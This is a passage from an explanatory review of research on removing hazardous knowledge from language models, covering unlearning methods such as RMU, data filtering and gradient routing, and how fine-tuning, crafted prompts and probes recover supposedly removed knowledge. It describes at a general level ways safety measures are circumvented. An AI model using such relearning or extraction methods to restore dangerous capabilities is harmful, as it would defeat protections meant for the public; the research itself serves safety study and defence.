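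In one sense, models do come to treat "harmful" as a group. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that helped models comply with harmful requests but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They likened the approach to lesion studies in neuroscience. Setting 0.0005–0.001% of the weights to zero (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful responses, even to prompts designed to get around refusals. The weights they found using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

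This result is striking for premise 4 because these requests have little in common except that developers do not want models to comply with them. But the separation appeared mainly in models that developers had already trained to behave safely. It seems to be a product of safety training rather than a natural division in what models know.

The weights also control what a model produces more than what it knows. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and fine-tuning on harmful examples brought back most of the harmful responses. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method on factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from other abilities. A developer who deleted these weights would therefore remove a model's readiness to give dangerous answers but leave much of the underlying knowledge in place.

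### Facts, skills and combinations

"Dangerous knowledge" can mean particular facts, a skill, or the ability to combine harmless facts. Some of these should be much easier to remove than others.

An isolated fact is the best candidate for removal. It resembles a model's stored location for the Space Needle, which researchers can change by editing one layer. But few facts are dangerous on their own, and a user who lacks only one may be able to look it up.

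The deletions by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a skill such as programming may depend on neurons that researchers can identify. But harmful and harmless uses often require the same skill. For example, a person has to find a flaw in a program before either repairing or exploiting it.

The ability to combine facts is the hardest to remove. Suppose two harmless facts, A and B, together imply a dangerous conclusion, C. Deleting C does not help if the model can work it out from A and B. The developer would have to remove A or B, which may have many good uses, or weaken the model's general reasoning. Developers also could not check every combination, since even 1,000 facts form 499,500 pairs. This problem presumably gets worse as models get better at reasoning, although none of the studies discussed here measures it.

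Tests of individual facts can also miss dangerous content, because a wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker. Lee and colleagues removed the answer options from the WMDP biology questions and had models write their own answers. After one unlearning method, a model got only 2.5% of the questions right, but at least one of three AI judges found usable detail in 16.9% of its responses. Before unlearning, the figures were 42.7% and 45.0%.

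### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

If related knowledge shares weights, removing one piece should also weaken the pieces most similar to it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy, by about 75% as much.

This may not mean the two facts are stored together. The effect hardly carried over to languages with different alphabets, so the researchers suspect the model was mostly forgetting what the English word "capital" means, or how to interpret it in such sentences. If so, the training damaged a route the model uses to recall many facts. The model would seem to have forgotten the capital of France, but anything that restored its understanding of the word could bring the fact back.

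The damage can be just as uneven across whole subjects. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology from three mixture-of-experts models by moving it into extra experts and then deleting them. This method, REX, is covered in "Training models so that knowledge can be removed". They then tested the models on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but 57–75% of the lost marks. When the researchers removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead, four computing subjects made up 3% of the questions but 27–46% of the lost marks.

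| Model and knowledge removed | Score on neighbouring subjects | Score on all other subjects | Neighbouring subjects' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 57% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 75% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% | 40% |
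| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 46% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% | 27% |

Qwen3.5's average over the whole exam fell by only about 5 points after the biology removal, but its average on the ten neighbouring subjects fell by 20. Because guessing gives 25%, it is more informative to measure each loss as a share of the score above 25%. By that measure, the model lost 87% on the hazardous questions, 32% on the neighbouring subjects and 5% on everything else. Some loss on the neighbouring subjects may be intended, because ordinary virology questions can touch on the same material as hazardous ones, but a doctor or biology student would notice it.

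REX is about as imprecise here as RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Gemma 4 scored 59.8% on the neighbouring subjects after REX and 60.4% after RMU.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested more directly whether shared structure causes the damage. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, using a training procedure that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then used three unlearning methods to remove the biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model with two of the methods, and about three-quarters as much with the third. The models lost more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science than of subjects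 less related to biology.

The researchers measured separation by comparing the models' representations, but their procedure also concentrated biology in particular weights, so the experiment does not show which of the two reduced the damage. They acknowledge that changing the degree of overlap may also have changed other things about the models.

These losses resemble those in encephalitis, although no source cited here makes the comparison. In Lambon Ralph and colleagues' account, slight distortion is enough to make patients confuse similar animals, such as a fox and a dog. A change aimed at hazardous virology may likewise damage knowledge of ordinary virology because the two are so similar. The comparison is limited because unlearning targets a category and encephalitis does not. But in both cases, similarity may matter more than category. If so, developers could expect the worst damage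 in the knowledge most similar to the target, whether or not it belongs to the same subject.

### The case for removing narrow topics

Removal could still be good enough in practice. In Jin and colleagues' study, scores in subjects outside biology and health fell by only 1 to 3 points, which many developers would probably accept in a model for the general public. Researchers who need the missing biology could use a version that retains it, under supervision.

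The target could also be much narrower than biology. *BioTIER* (2026) criticises both safeguards that refuse broad categories of biological content and permissive ones that do too little to restrict the information most relevant to misuse. If the most dangerous material is a small, specialised part of the field, a model might lose it without losing much that ordinary users need. The expert for Iranian geography suggests that ordinary training can occasionally dedicate some weights to a very narrow topic, though nobody has shown this happens for hazardous topics.

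Some early evidence suggests that narrower targets help. In a discussion below *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, one of its authors reported that a newer technique and more precisely chosen training text had reduced a model's WMDP score from 40% to 28%, close to chance, with hardly any increase in loss on general web text. But general web text contains little specialist biology, so the test could easily have missed damage to the harmless knowledge closest to the target.

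Roland and colleagues gave virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics their own removable weights, but only by training the model that way from the start. A developer would still have to decide which texts count as dangerous. If the definition is too narrow, a capable model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from the related material that remains. Broadening the definition would remove more legitimate science.

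## What happens when knowledge is removed after training

Developers usually decide which knowledge is too dangerous to release after the model has learned it. Pretraining a new model without the hazardous texts is expensive, so many researchers have tried unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Premise 5, that developers can cleanly and permanently remove whatever a model stores separately, depends partly on how well unlearning works.

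### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that many later studies of unlearning rely on. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

A test that asked for the most dangerous details would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those details, resembles them or forms part of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the researchers left out any that an expert considered too sensitive. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, because a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

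Li and colleagues tried to remove only the biology and cybersecurity knowledge, because they were not sure that removing the chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, while gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, the texts whose influence the developer wants to remove:

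$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial w}.$$

The trouble is that the loss, $-\log p$, has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of a hazardous answer from 1% to 0.01% makes no practical difference, but it doubles the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, so the method keeps changing weights that the model also needs for ordinary text. A common remedy, called gradient difference, trains normally on a retain set of harmless text at the same time. It minimises

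$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ determines how much weight the harmless text gets.

Li and colleagues developed a different method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which targets the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Let $h_t$ be the internal state at a chosen layer when the model reads word piece $t$, and $h^{\text{old}}_t$ the state of the original model at the same point. RMU minimises

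$$\underset{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\underset{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert h_t - h^{\text{old}}_t\rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term pushes the model towards the same meaningless state whenever it processes hazardous text, which leaves the later layers with nothing they can use. The second term keeps the model's activity on harmless text close to its original values. The training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

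In Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by only 1 point. Three older methods left the biology score at 43.8% or higher and lowered the MMLU score by about 7 points or more.

RMU was less precise than these averages suggest. The model kept most of its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles, so the training contained little information about how to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

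### Why a low score does not show that knowledge is gone

A model that fails a test, like a patient who fails one, may have lost the knowledge itself or only access to it. The patient SBY, for example, could describe most of the objects he could not name.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick the right answer from the model's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the answers, though on only two questions. The search succeeded with the original version of a larger model in fewer than 50 steps but failed with the unlearned version after 2,500.

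People later obtained hazardous information from RMU models with prompts they wrote by hand, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* The probes had therefore missed knowledge that remained. A probe measures only the activity that a prompt produces, so it may miss knowledge in the weights that the prompt does not activate. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

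Deeb and Roger propose a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is really gone, the weights should look no different from those of a model that learned the other date and then unlearned it. If $Y$ is the true answer and $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, then

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

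where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. No practical test can establish this directly, but the definition makes clear that removal concerns the weights and not just the answers.

They also deliberately built a model in which some knowledge was hidden rather than removed. They first trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays of invented people, until the model got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving some of the birthdays. Accuracy on these fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was still 82%. Because the first half had not changed, the model still contained everything it had learned. Further training quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

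Ordinary unlearning may sometimes do much the same. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares models' internal states on the same input before and after unlearning. The states were nearly identical for the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. The paper interprets this to mean that unlearning mainly changes how the model produces its output and leaves most of the stored knowledge intact. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because two states can be very similar overall and still differ in the detail that matters for one fact.

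### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model is retrained on facts it was supposed to forget and then answers correctly, the knowledge may have been hidden in its weights all along, or the model may have learned it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing the model on others. They chose facts that can't easily be inferred from one another, such as the years of different events in the 20th century, so any improvement on the dates left out of retraining must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

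They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. In each case, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught facts}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the untaught facts}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly exaggerates the recovery, because a model with no knowledge gets some questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which still recovers roughly four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

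Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge. A model can evidently lose most of its usefulness before it loses the knowledge targeted for removal.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the model learned in fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing would give at least 25%, so these methods may have actually removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is fairly superficial and therefore easier to reverse. If so, experiments that add invented facts to a finished model and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

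The test works better for exposing hidden knowledge than for proving that knowledge is gone. If the hidden facts were each stored in a different place, retraining on some of them might not uncover the rest. The test also works only for facts that can't be inferred from each other, and researchers could hardly divide a skill such as programming into parts that independent.

### Nine methods and ordinary further training

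Deeb and Roger tested methods from 2024 or earlier, but a more recent comparison found much the same problem. Jin and colleagues applied nine methods, including RMU, gradient ascent and several newer ones, to three recent mixture-of-experts models. They then fine-tuned each model on 250 million word pieces of general instruction-following text, with the parts about life sciences removed. Many developers routinely do this kind of training on open-weight models, with no intention of restoring hazardous knowledge.

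Of the methods that left Qwen3.5 usable, RMU removed the most biology knowledge, lowering the score from 83.2% to 44.1%. The further training brought the score back up to 78.3%.

| Model and knowledge removed | Original score | After RMU | After further training | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 97% |
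| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.5% | 40.6% | 44% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 35.7% | 51.2% | 67% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 26.8% | 35.7% | 37% |

Some other methods did no better. Gradient difference lowered Gemma 4's biology score to 28.6%, slightly below the score after RMU, but it then rose to 77.4%. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's biology score to 25.0% by wrecking the model. Its MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any of the school-level mathematics problems in another test. A few methods showed almost no rebound, but only because they had removed so little knowledge.

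The further training probably did not teach the models much hazardous biology, since it raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than 1 point. But that model already knew most of the answers, so it had little room to improve. A better control would be a model that had never seen the material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a study of image models that included such a control. Training only on the retained data restored the forgotten material in most of the unlearned models, but not in a model retrained without that material.

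*When Forgotten Facts Return* also cites several studies in which language models regained forgotten answers after training on data that contained none of them. One proposed explanation is that sentences in the new data are structured like the forgotten ones. The models could then be relearning how to answer questions of a certain form, using answers that were never removed.

Cybersecurity knowledge returned more slowly than biology knowledge in all three models, for unclear reasons, but RMU's removal of it was still far from permanent. Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, was more durable in all six cases.

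### Why training tends to hide knowledge

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* offers a reason so many methods fail in the same way. The gradient shows which changes would suppress an answer most quickly, and blocking access to a piece of knowledge may be quicker than erasing it. Once access is blocked, the knowledge no longer affects the output, so the gradient no longer shows how to erase it.

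An invented example with two numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the strength of an answer is

$$\text{output} = g \times s,$$

where $s$ is the stored knowledge and $g$ is a gate that lets it through. They start at $s = 5$ and $g = 1$. A small change to $g$ affects the output five times as much as the same change to $s$, so training mostly closes the gate. If it proceeds in very small steps, $s^2 - g^2$ stays at 24 throughout. When the gate reaches zero, the output is zero as well, but

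$$s = \sqrt{24} \approx 4.9.$$

The answer is gone, but 98% of the stored knowledge remains. At that point the gradient for $s$ is zero, so the method stops changing $s$. If many facts share the gate, retraining on a few will reopen it for all the rest, which is the pattern Deeb and Roger found.

The progress report describes two techniques that made removal more durable. One repeatedly trains a copy of the model to show the unwanted knowledge again, so that the gradient can keep removing it. The other, Disruption Masking, changes a weight only if unlearning would move it in a direction that also improves performance on the retain set. Together they outperformed TAR, the best existing method the researchers had tested, by 40%. The models still regained some of the knowledge under further training, and a later version that targeted a tendency to make threats also failed when the researchers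 deliberately trained the tendency back in.

Another approach is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. Knowledge that never appears in the first model's outputs is presumably unlikely to reach the second. The progress report cites work that found this made removal more robust, but training a large model this way can be very expensive.

Some researchers have instead tried to make the finished model hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, with a wide range of training settings. With the best settings, the protected model did as well as the original after fine-tuning. A defence may therefore seem strong only because its testers did not try hard enough to break it.

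### Choosing where to train

If unlearning fails because it blocks access to stored knowledge instead of changing it, a developer could try to find where the knowledge is stored and train only that part of the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, presented at ICML 2025).

Guo and colleagues started from Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which MLP layers add facts to the representation of a name before later parts of the model pick one out. Researchers use methods such as causal tracing to look for parts that affect the final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods tend to find the parts that pick out the fact, and that changing those parts would leave the fact available to any other part that could read it.

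Guo and colleagues looked for where facts enter the representation, using athletes who play one of three sports. They trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. The layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply were probably the ones that retrieved the sport. They then trained only the MLP steps in those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes and still give the right one for the others. For comparison, they trained an equal number of weights chosen by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model.

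The new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better when the researchers had trained the lookup layers. They then ran a version of Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the models on the real sports of half the athletes and asking about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information in models edited using causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models with edited lookup layers. Probes also found the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, and least often in the models with edited lookup layers.

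These results qualify the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact does not show where to edit it. It seems to help to know which parts of the model supply the fact, though knowing only which parts affect the answer may not help much. But the evidence about relearning comes from a single small task. When Guo and colleagues edited every athlete in one sport, the test was no longer valid, because a model that relearns that half of the athletes play basketball can guess that the rest do too. With a more varied set of facts, hardly anything returned after any of the edits, so the test could not show which edits were better.

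Hazardous biology would also be much harder to locate. The probes worked because there were only three possible answers. Guo and colleagues had another way to find lookup layers for more varied facts, but used it on at most 64 facts at a time.

### Personal data in known weights

None of these studies could check whether unlearning changed the right weights, because nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by training facts into places they had chosen.

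Researchers continued the pretraining of two open models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion, on ordinary text mixed with material about 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the model's layers. They then used a technique called gradient masking so that text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models could not memorise the data well enough.

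Boglioni and colleagues then asked each unlearning method to remove details of people in three of the groups and keep details of people in the other three. To measure how precisely a method hit its target, they gave every weight a score $s$ for how much it had changed, or how far it had moved back towards its value before the personal data. Their measure of precision is

$$P(s_{\text{target}} > s_{\text{other}}),$$

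the probability that a randomly chosen target weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Perfect aim would give 1, and changing weights without regard to where the data was stored would give 0.5. They tried several ways of calculating $s$ and reported the best result for each method.

The researchers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train. SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, but with less force as they become unlikely, which is meant to avoid the runaway damage of gradient ascent. As a control, the researchers added OracleGrad, which is gradient difference restricted to the correct weights.

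The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns give the percentage of word pieces the model still predicted correctly, both in the details it should have forgotten and in those it should have kept.

| Method | Details to forget | Details to keep | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
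| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO would look fairly successful if only the model's answers were tested, but it was barely better than chance at targeting the weights that stored the data. The pattern was the same for all four kinds of personal data and both models. The existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on targeting, and OracleGrad scored about 0.91. OracleGrad's high score is unsurprising, because it could change only the weights that stored the data. It matters more that such a simple method erased the data so well once it had the right location.

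Boglioni and colleagues next trained the models on details of other invented people and asked them repeatedly for the forgotten details. Many email addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. In the larger model, mostly the same people's addresses resurfaced after SimNPO and OracleGrad, so some details may be harder to forget than others.

Accurate targeting was not always necessary to resist this further training, though. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted it as well as OracleGrad did. After MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, which the researchers could not explain. But SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, whereas OracleGrad never lowered the score by more than 1.5.

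These are the most direct results on premise 5, because the data really was stored separately. They suggest that developers can remove such knowledge fairly cleanly if they know where it is, but that existing methods do not find the location by themselves. It is less certain how much of OracleGrad's success came from targeting that location, because the researchers did not compare it with the same method applied to the whole model. They also made the task easier by always removing one kind of detail and keeping another, such as removing email addresses and keeping licence numbers.

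Ordinary pretraining does not confine a subject to a known 15% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that locating knowledge may not always be realistic, and suggest that confining sensitive data to particular weights during training may be better.

### Relearning in damaged networks and patients

Researchers had seen forgotten items return without being retrained themselves long before anyone tried to make language models forget. In *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) taught a small network to connect 20 written words with their meanings and then damaged it. When they retrained it on 18 of the words, it also improved on the two they had left out.

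This can happen because the words share weights. Suppose that damage has changed the weights of a simple memory by $\delta$, and that items $a$ and $b$ are patterns of length 1. The error on $b$ is $\delta\cdot b$. Retraining on $a$ alone undoes the part of the damage that lies along $a$, so the error on $b$ becomes

$$\delta\cdot b - (\delta\cdot a)(a\cdot b).$$

If the damage caused an error of 1 on both items and their patterns have a similarity of 0.8, retraining on $a$ reduces the error on $b$ to 0.2. The network recovers the correct answer for $b$ only because the damaged weights still contain the old ones. If a lesion had set every weight to zero, retraining on $a$ could not restore an unrelated answer for $b$.

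Plaut (1996), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that how much a network recovered depended heavily on where it was damaged. In another simulation, retraining on unusual members of a category helped the untrained words more than retraining on typical ones. So a model that fails to recover in one relearning test might still recover with different training examples.

Patients can show similar effects. Coltheart and Byng (1989), in *A Treatment for Surface Dyslexia*, retaught a man some of the words he misread after a brain injury, and he also improved on words they had not retaught. Relearning seems more fragile in semantic dementia. Graham, Patterson and colleagues (1999) described a man with the disease who relearned many names through regular practice but lost them again after he stopped. That is closer to what we would expect if the knowledge itself was disappearing,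 although the disease was also still damaging his brain.

### Loss, distortion or blocked access

The comparison between unlearned models and these patients is this reference's own inference and does not appear in the studies of unlearning. If unlearning destroyed knowledge as semantic dementia seems to, a model should need about as much training to regain a fact as one that had never learned it, and retraining on other facts should not help it regain that fact. The results for most methods tested on knowledge from pretraining look quite different.

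RMU resembles distortion, the explanation that Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed for encephalitis, in that activity still passes through the model but forms the wrong pattern. But distortion leads a patient to call a fox a dog, whereas Li and colleagues' unlearned model produced gibberish when they tried to force the hazardous answers out of it. RMU also sends all hazardous text towards the same meaningless state, rather than just blurring the differences between similar things.

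Most unlearning probably resembles blocked access more than lost knowledge. Blocked access explains why facts return together, why training on unrelated text can bring them back, and why a model can fail a test when the layers that hold the answers have not changed. But the invented birthdays that stayed forgotten after two of Deeb and Roger's methods, and most of the personal data that OracleGrad erased, look more like real losses.

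Permanently losing access to knowledge can disable a patient as much as losing the knowledge itself. But blocking access in an open-weight model offers much less protection than removing the knowledge, because anyone who has the weights can keep training the model until it regains access.

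## Training models so that knowledge can be removed

Boglioni and colleagues confined details about invented people to weights they had chosen, and even a simple method could then erase most of those details. Developers don't know which weights store such knowledge in an ordinary model, but they can plan for removal before training. They can leave hazardous texts out, or train the model on them and control which weights those texts change. These methods are the fairest test of premise 5 because they build in the separation that removal depends on.

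### Leaving hazardous text out

In data filtering, a classifier scores each document for how hazardous it seems, the developer discards the documents above a threshold, and the model trains on the rest. Researchers usually judge other methods against filtering, because a model is very unlikely to contain hidden knowledge of something that was never in its training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied filtering training data as a way to protect open-weight models. It reports that earlier safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that filtering resists such fine-tuning better than unlearning does, and notes that the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. The classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous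 documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and the filter discarded more than 8% of the training data.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of the model's hazardous knowledge that disappeared was

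$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 33\%.$$

Scores on general knowledge, code, prose and harmless science did not fall significantly. This is an encouraging sign that the model retained other knowledge, but the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Many models in later experiments start at around 80%.

In tests on sample documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at spotting hazardous material, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller classifier. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this is because they had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, which may differ a good deal from real ones. They did not test whether fine-tuning would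 restore the missing knowledge.

Filtering has two main weaknesses. It relies on labels, which are never perfect, partly because a dangerous paragraph can appear in an otherwise harmless document. It also produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public has to train two models, and another for each further combination of subjects.

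### Routing what a model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that could help with both problems. The model reads everything, but the developer decides which weights each text may change. In its simplest form, the ordinary training step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,m_w(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w},$$

where $m_w(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ may change weight $w$ and 0 if it may not. The model can still use all its weights to make predictions. If hazardous texts can change only one part of the model, the developer can delete that part after training.

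Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and restricted how its middle layers could learn to predict the word "California". In those layers, it could learn to do so only through the first of the many numbers in its running representation. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California". The model had apparently learned to represent related ideas in the same place.

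They then tried the method on virology, in a model with 700 million weights. They chose 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not in itself at all selective, since it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94 and on hazardous biology texts by only 1.69.

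The difference appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the damaged model on web text for 32 steps and then on two hazardous texts for up to 20 steps. Compared with the original model, loss was then only 0.03 higher on web text (about 3% in perplexity) but still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology (about 20%). The gap was nearly as large when they excluded the 20 chosen words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. However, fine-tuning on two texts is a very mild test of relearning.

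### Absorption

The results for "Oregon" and "Texas" are examples of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, the tendency of a removable part to collect related knowledge from texts that nobody labelled. They propose that it happens in three steps:

1. Labelled texts teach the removable part something useful about the subject.
2. That part then helps the model predict unlabelled texts on the same subject, so the model makes smaller errors on them.
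3. Smaller errors mean smaller gradients, so the rest of the model learns less from those texts.

An invented example shows why this could be valuable. Suppose that a correct prediction requires $a + b = 1$, where $a$ comes from the removable part and $b$ from the rest of the model, and that the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1-a-b)^2.$$

Training on unlabelled text raises $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts until they add up to 1. If labelled text has already raised $a$ to 0.9, unlabelled text adds only 0.05 to each, so deleting the removable part, $a$, leaves 0.05. A model trained on filtered data has no removable part, so training it on the same unlabelled text raises $b$ to 1.

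Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also did more harm to the model's performance on the other stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering's removal was the hardest to undo by retraining. An older design, DEMix, failed unless every story had a label, which fits the proposed explanation well. DEMix passes each text through only the expert for its own label, so the removable expert is never used on unlabelled text and cannot absorb it.

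### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject can change only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
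- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero after training. Cloud and colleagues previously blocked gradients at points inside the network, which disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let unwanted text change some of the other weights. SGTM instead calculates every gradient normally and then discards the ones for weights that should not change.

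To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million word pieces. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 word pieces of Spanish. They call the ratio between the two numbers leakage:

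$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. The training method's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The trend is promising, but even the largest of these models is tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

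Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of a trained model. Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights, as expected. But the other weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they seemed to learn. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. So the explanation for absorption is plausible but incomplete.

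Their more realistic experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. They labeled the articles with an existing Wikipedia classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows roughly what share of its training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

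| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography and history | 110% | 115% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general subjects because they spent the time saved on biology reading more about everything else.

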